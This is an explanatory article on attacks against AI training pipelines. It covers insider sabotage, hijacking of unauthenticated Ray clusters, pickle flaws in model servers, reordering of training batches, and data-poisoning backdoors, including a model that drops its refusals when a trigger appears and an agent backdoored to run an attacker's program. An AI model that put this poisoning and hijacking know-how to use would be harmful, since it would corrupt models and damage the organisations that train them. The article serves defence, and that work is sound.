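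An insider may also know what the investigators are doing. The former colleagues say Tian attended the daily troubleshooting meetings and belonged to the group chat where engineers discussed what they would test next. They believe he adjusted his code in response, a claim that login records alone couldn't prove. A team that suspects tampering may therefore have to limit part of its investigation to a few people, even though an ordinary fault is easier to find when everyone shares what they know.

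An employee's login can also keep working after the employee no longer needs it. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports on an engineer surnamed Wang at another Beijing company. The company had told his department to move its files off a cluster and stop using it, but his old password still worked in September 2024, about a month after the deadline. He logged in and used administrator rights to delete another department's files, including training data and models. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space for a model belonging to an outside acquaintance. A court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

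Wang's company lost 89 TB and had to halt its projects, but its maintenance staff noticed the deletion within 17 hours. If Tian's former colleagues are right, ByteDance's engineers spent more than four months looking for faults in their hardware and settings before anyone found the altered code.

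## Ray, ShadowMQ and queues that accept anyone's commands

Tian and Wang both used logins that their employers had given them, but attackers have needed no login on many clusters that run Ray. Ray is open-source software, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads Python programs across many machines. Companies use it to train, fine-tune and run models. For years its job queue accepted work from anyone who could reach it over the network, and criminals have used this to take over clusters since at least September 2023.

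### How a stranger's job runs on a Ray cluster

A Ray cluster has a head machine, which coordinates the work, and worker machines, which do most of it. The head machine runs a dashboard, a web page where engineers can watch the cluster. The service behind that page also accepts jobs. A job is essentially a command and a description of the software it needs. Ray runs the command and keeps its output in a job history, which anyone with access to the dashboard can read.

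The service is meant to run commands, but Ray didn't check who had sent them. Slurm, the scheduler on Alps, ties each job to a user account and limits the job to what that user may do. Ray had no accounts and treated every well-formed request as legitimate. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* quotes a researcher who said that an attacker needed only some basic Python and a connection to the right port, from the internet or a local network. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

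A stranger's job gets the same permissions as everyone else's. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found that jobs ran as root, the administrator account, on many of the clusters it examined. A stranger's job can read the environment variables, open any storage the cluster can access and ask Ray to start programs on the other machines. If the cluster is training a model, that storage usually includes the checkpoints and the training data.

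### Anyscale's position and its critics

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four and disputed this one. The company argued that Ray exists to run the code it receives, and its documentation states that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." OSV's catalogue entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, still marks the flaw as disputed and gives Anyscale's view that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant to be used outside a strictly controlled network. Anyscale accepted that Ray should check who submits a job, but postponed the change because it was complex and might break existing programs.

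This is a reasonable position, since many services inside data centres trust their own network, and a firewall that admits only the cluster's machines keeps outsiders out.

Critics reply that many people don't deploy Ray that way. Oligo Security found ready-made templates, and an official guide, that set the dashboard to listen on every network its machine was connected to, which could include the internet if there was no firewall. The industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs. The dispute also hid the problem, because many scanners skip disputed flaws. And since there was no fixed version, installing updates didn't remove the flaw.

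Anyscale was right that Ray has to run code, but that doesn't justify leaving out authentication, which controls whose code it runs. A firewall would not have stopped an intern in Tian's position, who could have submitted jobs to an unauthenticated Ray cluster anonymously. Anyscale has since moved towards its critics by adding built-in authentication. In the company's announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) called authentication a "missing layer" in Ray's security.

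### Mining and stolen passwords, 2023–2024

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the flaw for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The earliest sign was a reverse shell opened on 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. Ray's job histories still contained the attackers' commands, which made them useful evidence.

Most of the intruders wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and one attacker ranked 148th out of 3,216 members of a mining pool. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and estimated that the machines involved might be worth almost $1 billion. The estimate is partly based on Amazon's list prices, which went up to $858,480 a year for one machine, and it includes machines that attackers may not have reached.

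Several job histories showed that the intruders had also copied the machine's file of password hashes. Oligo found many other credentials in readable form on the compromised machines, including database passwords, keys to cloud accounts and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. The attackers could have taken all of these, though Oligo gives little evidence that anyone used them. Some of the tokens gave write access to companies' Hugging Face accounts, where the holder could have replaced a published model with an altered one.

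Oligo says that attackers with this much control could also have stolen models, reduced their accuracy or infected them during training. Its researchers saw mining and the theft of password hashes, but they inferred the possibility of infected models from the attackers' access and give no example of an altered model. The inference is sound, but miners had little reason to tamper with models, because a hijacked GPU earns money immediately and a backdoor has to be sold first. However, few victims would have known how to check their weights for changes.

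Anyscale's reply, *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, described the affected clusters as misconfigured and offered a tool for checking whether a cluster is reachable from outside.

### The 2025 campaign

A second campaign, by different attackers, came to light in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how it spread. The attackers sent a tiny test job to addresses across the internet, and any server that ran the job contacted them, so they could identify open clusters without examining each one.

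They then submitted a job that retrieved a list of the cluster's working machines from Ray and started a copy of their program on each one. Ray lets engineers choose which machine runs a task, so the attackers didn't need another flaw to spread through a cluster. When a program failed, they read the error message in the job history and sent a corrected version. They also used captured clusters to search for new ones.

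One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Miners were using all the processing power on about 60% of the cluster. Elsewhere the attackers mined on A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour, or roughly $26,000 to $35,000 a year each. In one case Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use. A training job that needed that memory would probably have crashed for no obvious reason.

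Rival gangs fought over the same machines, and this may have done more harm to training than the mining did. The attackers' scripts killed competing miners, and one rule targeted any process other than their own miner that used more than 25% of a processor. Training workers and data loaders routinely use that much. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the gangs often stopped legitimate workloads, but they don't say whether any of those were training runs. A killed worker would look to its owner like an ordinary crash, as the killed processes at ByteDance allegedly did. An automatic restart might then put the job back on the same compromised machine.

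The attackers took database credentials from the settings of Ray jobs, which gave them full control of a company's production database. Some machines held model weights in pickle files, and one server was connected to a network drive with 240 GB of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers could have stolen such models, but don't report seeing it happen. The Next Web's later article *CISA orders a three-day patch* treats the theft as established, describing the systems as mined for "whole repositories of source code and models".

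The campaign was hard to shut down. GitLab removed the attackers' files on 5 November, but by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they had a new account within two hours.

### What the figure of 230,000 servers means

The most quoted number from the campaign is 230,000 servers, but accounts differ on what happened to them. Lumelsky and Elbaz use it for Ray servers exposed to the internet. They add that only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised and that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* also describes the 230,000 as accessible from the web, but then says that many servers belonging to start-ups and research organisations "have been compromised". Oligo's researchers had said only that many of the exposed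 servers belonged to such organisations. The Next Web says the 230,000 servers were "scanned". Nobody has published a total for the servers that attackers took over in 2025.

The number of exposed servers is uncertain too. It appears to come from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare it with the few thousand servers they had seen in 2024, but a caption in the same post calls it a tenfold increase, which would put the 2024 figure at about 20,000. *March 28, 2024* (2024), from Censys, another scanning company, counted 315 affected hosts worldwide in the same month that Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers.

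Part of the gap may come from the companies counting different things. A cluster of a thousand machines can have a single dashboard, so a scan would find one host where an investigator might report a thousand servers. Decoys also inflate a count, since one operator can run many. Exposure probably grew between 2024 and 2025, but these figures don't show by how much.

### A web page that submits jobs

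Anyscale's advice to isolate Ray relies on attackers being outside the isolated network. A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let attackers in through a developer's web browser. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) credits a researcher at Oligo with the initial idea and Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, with the full attack.

Many developers run a small copy of Ray on their laptops, where only programs on the same laptop, including the browser, can reach it. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another site, and they identify sites largely by name. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's site name points first to the attacker's server and moments later to the developer's machine. Because the name is the same both times, the browser lets the page's script communicate with Ray.

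Ray tried to block this attack by refusing job submissions that carried a browser's usual identifying label. But Firefox and Safari allow a script to change that label, so a malicious script could still submit a job. Chrome doesn't allow the change, so the attack failed there. For a developer using Firefox or Safari, opening a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement, was enough to trigger the attack. The same method could reach Ray clusters on a company's private network, because an employee's browser is already inside the firewall.

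Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix or stop using the software. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, confirmed on Anyscale's behalf that the listing was accurate. CISA doesn't publish details of attacks, so the public doesn't know who the victims were or whether any of them were training models.

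OSV's *CVE-2026-27482* describes a related flaw from 2026. Ray's browser defence covered requests to create or change something, but not requests to delete. If the dashboard was reachable, a web page could delete jobs or shut down the part of Ray that serves models. It couldn't run code this way, but deleting jobs is also a form of queue poisoning. Ray 2.54.0 fixed the flaw.

### Ray's shared token

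Version 2.52.0 also let operators require a token, a long random secret that every machine and user must send with each request. Ray drops requests without the correct token. Requiring one would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the first job, unless the attackers had obtained the token. It also stops the browser attack, since a malicious page can't read or guess the token.

The check probably helped few people at first, because it was off unless an operator turned it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* lists that default as a separate flaw, with a severity score of 9.3. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the check on by default for clusters that run on one machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Operators can still turn it off, but they must do so explicitly on every machine. If one machine has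 the check on and another has it off, the connection fails instead of proceeding without authentication.

The token has weaknesses that matter on a shared cluster. Everyone uses the same one, so it doesn't identify who sent a request. It doesn't expire, and changing it requires restarting the cluster. Unless the operator adds encryption, it crosses the network in readable form. The documentation recommends keeping it in a file instead of an environment variable, where other code might read it, but on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, Ray's set-up tool automatically puts it in an environment variable. A malicious job that gets into such a cluster, perhaps through an altered code repository as in IBM's tests, could probably read the token and submit more jobs.

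Ray also supports access control through Kubernetes, where an administrator grants individual users permission to use a particular cluster. This is closer to Slurm's accounts, and it lets a company remove one person's access without changing everyone's token.

### Commands in Airflow's message queue

Operators have a reason to guard a job queue, because it is supposed to run programs. Attackers can also run commands through a message queue if a worker trusts its messages, even though such a queue looks more harmless. A simple example is a flaw in Apache Airflow, which teams use to schedule data processing, including the preparation of training data.

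In one common arrangement, Airflow's scheduler sends tasks to its workers through a broker, a separate server (usually Redis or RabbitMQ) that holds a message for each task until a worker is free. Each message contained the command for the worker to run, normally Airflow's own command for starting a particular task.

Up to version 1.10.10, an Airflow worker ran whatever command it found in a message from the broker (CVE-2020-11981). Anyone who could write to the broker could run any program on a worker, even without an Airflow account or access to the worker. An attacker could get in if the broker had no password, or if they found its password in a configuration file or environment variable. An administrator who thought of the broker as temporary storage might not realise that write access also let people run programs on the workers.

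Airflow's developers fixed this in version 1.10.11 by having the worker check that each command begins with the words for running an Airflow task. The check is sensible, but it covers only the beginning of the command and doesn't verify who sent it. Someone with write access to the broker could presumably still request a genuine task at the wrong time. In a pipeline that prepares training data, that might overwrite a finished dataset with an older version.

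The advisory describes what an attacker could do but doesn't report any attacks. Airflow's developers fixed a related flaw, CVE-2020-11982, in the same release. That flaw could cause the worker to run code while decoding a message, before it had read the command inside. The same mistake appeared years later in software for running language models.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

Many programs that serve large language models split the work among several processes, which exchange messages directly, without a broker, through a library called ZeroMQ. The library's Python version has a function that receives a Python object by unpickling whatever arrives. A pickle can run code when a program loads it, so anyone who can send a message to a process that uses this function can run code inside that process.

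Oligo found this in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models, and Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. Oligo's researchers then found the same pattern in other projects and published the results in November 2025 as ShadowMQ. They listed vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used open-source programs for running language models, along with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve.

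The flaw had spread partly through copied code. SGLang's developers noted in a comment that they had adapted a vulnerable file from vLLM, and Max Server's developers had borrowed from both projects. Reusing code is normal in open-source software, but fixing the original doesn't fix the copies, so someone has to notice and repair the flaw in each project separately.

The projects responded in different ways:

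| Project | Response by the time Oligo published |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Left the flaw in an older engine and made an unaffected one the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | Kept pickle but added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Max Server | Fixed |
| SGLang | Partly fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve | Not fixed |

The danger depends on who can send a message. In vLLM's older engine, the flaw affected models spread over several machines. The secondary machines connected to a primary one and unpickled what it sent them, so an attacker had to take over the primary or impersonate it. That is much harder than finding an open port, but an intruder on one machine could use the flaw to spread to the rest.

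Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to servers running models. An open ZeroMQ port isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the program behind it may not use pickle. Oligo based its ShadowMQ findings on code and tests, and didn't report that criminals had used the flaw, although they had used the one in Ray.

### When a model server is part of training

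A server that answers customers' questions has no direct effect on training, even if an attacker controls it. In reinforcement learning, however, the same software often generates the rollouts that the model learns from. OpenRLHF and verl, two popular open-source libraries for this kind of training, use Ray to coordinate the machines and can use vLLM to generate rollouts. Operators who use Ray and vLLM together have to protect both the Ray job queue and the model server.

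An attacker who ran code on a rollout server could copy the current weights, because the trainer keeps sending the server new ones to keep its model up to date. They could also change the rollouts before the trainer received them, and the messages would still be properly formatted and come from a trusted machine. If the trainer unpickled those messages, the attacker could run code on the trainer too. These consequences follow from how the systems work, and there appears to be no public report of anyone attacking a training run this way.

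Evaluation servers are a milder case. They usually load a finished checkpoint and report a score, so an attacker who compromised one could steal the checkpoint or falsify the score, which might lead engineers to keep a bad model or discard a good one.

### Restricting who can reach a queue

The easiest protection is to limit which machines can reach the queue. An operator can set the service to listen on one private network, put a firewall in front of it and require anyone outside to go through a gateway that checks their identity. Saglam points out that every machine inside Ray's network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work, so the boundary should be as small as the job allows. The browser flaw showed that developers' laptops need the same precautions.

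Isolation and authentication work best together because each protects against a common failure of the other. A firewall rule can disappear when someone copies a template, and a password can end up in a public code repository. Among message queues, Redis and RabbitMQ support passwords and encrypted connections, and ZeroMQ can authenticate the other side with cryptographic keys. But operators have to turn these features on, and a small research team may not see the need on a network it considers private.

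### Making messages harder to abuse

The next step is to limit what a forged message can do if it gets through. Replacing pickle with JSON, or another format that holds only data, prevents a message from running code while a program decodes it. This wouldn't have fixed Airflow's command flaw, because that message was ordinary text that the worker ran as a command after decoding it. A safer design has workers accept only a fixed list of operations, such as "process this shard", and check every value that comes with them.

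Authentication at the connection tells a broker who is sending a message, but it doesn't protect a message that an intruder changes while it waits in the queue. A signature on the message does. For a training job, the person or service submitting it would sign a description that includes:

- a hash of the code and of the container image
- the settings, the dataset and the checkpoint to start from
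- the name of the run and a unique job number
- a time after which the job is no longer valid.

Before starting the job, the worker checks the signature, then compares the hashes with the files it is about to use. If someone has altered the code since the submitter signed the job, as IBM's testers did when they reached a SageMaker machine, the hashes won't match. Signing the name of a repository branch wouldn't help, because the name stays the same when the code changes.

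TensorRT-LLM's fix uses a secret key that both sides share, so any process that can check a message can also forge one. That is acceptable between two processes on the same machine, but on a large cluster, one compromised worker could use the key to send commands to all the others. Digital signatures avoid this because the workers hold only the public key, which can't be used to forge messages.

An insider with permission to sign jobs can still sign a harmful one, although the signature would at least tie the job to an account. For important runs, a company can require a second person's signature.

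### Replayed and missing messages

A replayed message still has a valid signature, so the worker needs another way to recognise a message it has already handled. Usually the sender gives each message a unique number and an expiry time, and the worker stores each number it has seen until that message expires.

Legitimate retries complicate this. If a worker crashes halfway through a task, many brokers give the same message to another worker, and a strict rule against repeats would leave the task unfinished. The coordinator can solve this by issuing a new signed attempt with its own number. Another solution is to store each result under the job's number and ignore later copies, so running the task twice has the same effect as running it once.

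| What the attacker does | What would catch it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or changes a message | A signature | The attacker has the signing key |
| Replays a message | A unique number and an expiry time | The worker loses its list of used numbers in a crash |
| Reorders messages | Consecutive numbers | Many workers share a queue, so each one sees gaps anyway |
| Drops a message | Consecutive numbers, or a missing result | It was the last message, and nobody expects a reply |

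A dropped stop command is a special case because the worker can't detect that one is missing. The coordinator can avoid relying on stop commands by giving each worker permission to run for, say, ten minutes at a time, and renewing that permission with a fresh signed message. If an attacker blocks the messages, the worker stops when its permission runs out. However, a network fault lasting more than ten minutes also stops the run.

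### Limiting what a worker can do

None of these checks helps much if an attacker already controls a worker, so each worker should have as few permissions as possible. It needs to take tasks and return results, but it rarely needs to submit jobs. RabbitMQ can grant permission to read a queue separately from permission to write to it, so a worker that can only read from the task queue can't add tasks for other workers. A rollout server receives weights and sends back rollouts, so it doesn't need a password for the checkpoint storage. Credentials that expire after an hour are also less useful to a thief than the permanent ones that Oligo found in Ray's environment variables.

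Ray makes some of this difficult because its workers share a token with the whole cluster and its programs routinely start tasks on other machines. So teams that don't trust each other are probably better off with separate clusters, even though some GPUs will sit idle when one team has less work than another.

Most training workers also have little need for the open internet once their software and data are in place. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped much of what Oligo saw, because the test jobs, the miners and the reverse shells all had to contact an outside server.

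## Experiments on corrupting the data queue

An attacker who can't run commands on a cluster can still harm a model by interfering with the examples it trains on. Some experiments leave every example intact and change only the order or timing, while others add a few poisoned documents to a huge dataset. The closest thing to a real case is at ByteDance, where Tian's former colleagues accuse him of altering the data sampler and adding noise to stored features. The rest of the evidence comes from tests.

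### Why training assumes a random order

Nearly all neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it such as Adam. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so the software estimates it from one batch. If each of N batches is equally likely to come next, the estimate is right on average:

E[∇L_batch] = (1/N) Σ ∇Lᵢ = ∇L

The error from any one batch may be large, but the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel out over many steps. Someone who chooses the batches can make the errors add up instead.

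The order of batches can affect the trained model even when every batch appears exactly once. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the gradient w, so training on it moves the weight towards 0. Batch B has the gradient w − 1, which moves it towards 1. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.45 and then to 0.505. If B comes first, it goes to 0.55 and then to 0.495, so the later batch has slightly more influence in both cases.

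Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the effect of N batches as:

θ_end = θ_start − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ + smaller terms

Here θ denotes the weights, η is the learning rate, and ∇²Lⱼ describes how batch j's gradient changes with the weights. The order of the batches doesn't affect the first sum, but it does affect the double sum, which the attacker manipulates. In the example, the double sum comes to ±0.005.

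### Damaging a model by reordering its data

The attacker in these experiments controls only how batches are assembled and can't alter an image or a label. In the harder version of the attack, they also can't see the model or know anything about the dataset in advance. Their code could be in the sampler, the operating system's file handling, the storage manager or the software that fetches data ahead of time. On a large cluster, different teams or companies may run these components.

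During the first pass over the data, the attacker lets training proceed normally, records the examples and uses them to train a small model. The small model's loss on an example roughly predicts the real model's loss. From the second pass on, the attacker uses the small model's losses to order the data from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or in one of two alternating patterns. They can reorder whole batches without changing their contents, or regroup the examples so that each batch contains ones with similar losses.

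Shumailov and colleagues tested this on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and on AG News, a set of news articles labeled by topic. The ranges below cover the four orderings, with 32 examples per batch. Each figure comes from the best version of the model during the run.

| Dataset | Normal test accuracy | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
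|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Regrouping damaged the image models even more than the table shows. Their best versions came from the first pass, when the attacker was still only collecting data, and in almost all later passes they did little better than random guessing.

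Reordering whole batches is easier to defeat than regrouping examples, because it relies on every pass using the same batches. When the software drew new batches on each pass, reordering left accuracy on CIFAR-10 within about one percentage point of normal. Regrouping still worked, leaving the best CIFAR-10 models with accuracy between 11% and 35%.

A brief attack can also have a lasting effect. In one test, the attacker delivered batches from easiest to hardest only during the tenth pass, and the model was still 3 percentage points worse at the hundredth. Batches that each contained a single class did more damage, undoing most of the model's progress.

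### A backdoor made from unaltered images

Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor without adding the trigger to the training data. A batch's gradient is an average over its examples, so two quite different batches can have nearly the same gradient. The attacker computes the gradient of a private batch of doctored images that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. They then draw 300 random batches of genuine images and deliver the one with the closest gradient. The weights move roughly as they would have if the model had trained on the doctored images.

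The method reorders the examples, replaying some and dropping others. Most models picked up the backdoor after three to five batches built this way.

The trigger was a flag-like pattern covering the whole image. When the attacker could compute gradients with the real model, 91% of images with the pattern got the attacker's label. The rate was about 10% for a model trained normally and over 99% for one trained on doctored images. With only a substitute model, the attacker reached 68% at best. Both results varied widely with the label the attacker chose. A trigger made of nine white lines was much weaker, at 34% with the real model and 18% with a substitute. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

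The attack was less reliable on text. With a trigger of 50 commas and access to the real model, it succeeded 69% of the time with batches of 32 articles but only 5% with batches of 128.

### Game of Threads

Delaying a worker can do similar damage. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) considered a customer who trains a model on machines rented from a cloud company they don't trust. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to keep the machine's operator from reading its memory and can prove which code it is running. The operator can't alter the weights or the data, but still controls the operating system, which decides when each worker runs.

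In asynchronous training, workers share one set of weights and update it without waiting for each other. A worker may compute its gradient from weights that the others have since changed, which makes its update stale. This normally does little harm because the workers run at similar speeds.

The simplest attack exploits the learning rate, which in these tests started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001. The operating system pauses one worker early in training and resumes it at the end. The worker still has the old learning rate, so its update is about 100 times too large. The update points in a sensible direction but overshoots, and a few such updates can ruin a finished model.

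An attacker who wants a particular error has to pause a worker when its batch contains unusually many images from one class. With ten classes and 64 images per batch, each class averages 6.4 images, but chance occasionally produces a batch with about 19 from one class. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expected one or two such batches for a given class before the learning rate first fell. The operating system can identify them without reading the images, by tracking which parts of memory a worker requests, if it has a record of where each class is stored. When two paused workers each applied an update from a lopsided batch, the model chose the attacker's label for 26% to 37% of test images, depending on the label, compared with the normal 10%.

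The attack can also work without an outdated learning rate. The operating system holds back many workers whose gradients all come from the same old weights and similarly lopsided batches, then releases them together. Each update is normal in size, so this version needs many more workers.

If training continues after the attack, the model recovers, so the attacker has to strike just before the run ends. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the damage and the pausing separately. To test the damage, they added code to real PyTorch training to apply the harmful updates. To test the pausing, they used a prototype that didn't compute gradients and paused its workers on a machine with Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment.

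Making the workers wait for each other after every pass would stop the learning-rate attack, and so would keeping the learning rate on a central server. Neither would stop the version that uses many stale gradients.

### How much of this applies to large runs

The attack in *Game of Threads* mostly doesn't apply to the main training of today's large language models. The workers training these models combine gradients at every step, so if an operating system pauses one worker, the rest wait. The pause delays training, which costs money, but it doesn't change the weights.

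Reinforcement learning is a possible exception when the rollouts come from separate machines. An attacker who held back rollouts could make the trainer learn from answers from a much older version of the model. A limit on the age of rollouts would prevent this, as long as the age comes from a signed record, not a label the attacker can edit.

The ordering attacks are harder to judge. Large language models often train on most of their data only once, so an attacker in the loader couldn't use a first pass to study it, though someone with access to the stored data could study it beforehand. Batches of millions of tokens also average out more of the differences between examples, which fits the weaker results on text with larger batches. But a compromised sampler could fill whole batches with one language or one source, and a large batch doesn't average out a bias that all its examples share.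 The tests show that the order of the data is worth protecting, but they used small classifiers, so they don't show how much reordering would damage a run the size of Apertus's.

More recent experiments on the timing of data in language-model training also used poisoned text, which lets an attacker plant a backdoor much more directly.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could insert. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the percentage. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

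The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had versions with half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

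A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a short trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured the effect using perplexity, which shows how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

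With 250 documents, every model size passed that mark, with increases above 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same number probably works at every size because larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which offsets the extra clean text.

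This is a tiny change for someone who can already write to the data queue. At 4 bytes per token, the documents would take up about 1.7 MB, compared with the 63 TB in Apertus's shards.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its checkpoints and optimizer state. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The examples were somewhat less effective when more of them were put in each batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

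They also inserted fully poisoned batches about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, at the halfway point and near the end. With the learning rate held constant, four batches were enough to implant the backdoor at each point. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, which is far more poison than 250 documents. The backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text, so an attacker who can both add to and reorder a dataset would do best to move the poisoned documents towards the end.

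Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it scored about the same on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

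Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not especially useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Models also go through further training before release, which removed the pretraining backdoors in Souly and colleagues' tests. The study also doesn't show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250 for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

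### Later tests of the 250-document result

Backdoors can survive that later training, but the successful tests used much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included the poison. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor still made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

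With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was made of rare characters. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the rare-character figure to 1.4%, or about 14 of 1,000 prompts, in a single run. That is ten times as many documents as in the 250-document study, yet the effect was much weaker. The result is still serious because an agent may encounter a trigger many times and needs to run the attacker's program only once.

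The number of documents needed therefore seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do, and the amount of clean data can matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning backdoor that makes a model answer Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the amount of clean data made little difference, even at 400,000 clean examples. But with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor disappeared from one model when poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400.

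Training on the poisoned examples alone barely produced the behaviour. Even with 100,000 of them, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time. A developer who tested a suspicious set of examples by training a model on them alone might therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

Outsiders also have to get their documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text left in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. To allow for a lower chance, the paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which it describes as feasible with automated commenting. An insider with write access to the shards can add the documents directly.

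### What a random audit would find

One response is to have people read a random sample of the data. If auditors sample a fraction p of the documents, the chance that they draw at least one of 250 poisoned ones is approximately:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁰

If an attack uses 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% sample has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of including at least one of them. A 0.1% sample has about a 22% chance. An attack that needs 2,500 documents is much easier to find, since a 0.1% sample then has about a 92% chance of including at least one.

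The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, even a 1% sample would contain 2.6 million documents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 22 years of full-time work.

An auditor who draws a poisoned document may also fail to recognise it. If auditors recognise only one in ten, the chance of finding any with a 1% sample falls from 92% to 22%. Web text contains plenty of gibberish from broken pages, so an auditor might dismiss even the gibberish documents in the 250-document study. The documents that Hu and colleagues wrote would be harder to spot because they read like ordinary technical notes that mention the trigger and the command in passing. They also worked better than imitation conversations, at 92.7% compared with 3.2%.

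However, recognising one poisoned document can be enough to find others, because a program can then search the whole dataset for the same trigger or web address. This is probably the best argument for auditing small samples. But Souly and colleagues point to a method by Bouaziz and others in which the attacker's intended prompt and response never appear in the training data, so a search for that text would find nothing.

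### Protecting approved data

Besides checking the data before training, a team needs to ensure that workers read the same data it checked. It can do this by computing a hash for every shard when it approves the dataset, then signing the complete list of hashes. The list should cover the index files too, since changing where a document begins or ends changes what the model learns.

A shard in Apertus's dataset averaged about 22 GB, so hashing one takes a while, and a worker may need only a small part of it. Hashes of smaller blocks let the worker check just the part it reads. The worker should run the check itself, as late as possible, because an attacker could alter the data between the check and its use.

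Hashes catch added and changed data if the worker refuses anything that isn't on the approved list, and they also reveal missing files. They don't catch documents that were poisoned before the team approved them, or a sampler that skips, repeats or reorders approved examples.

### Fixing the batch order in advance

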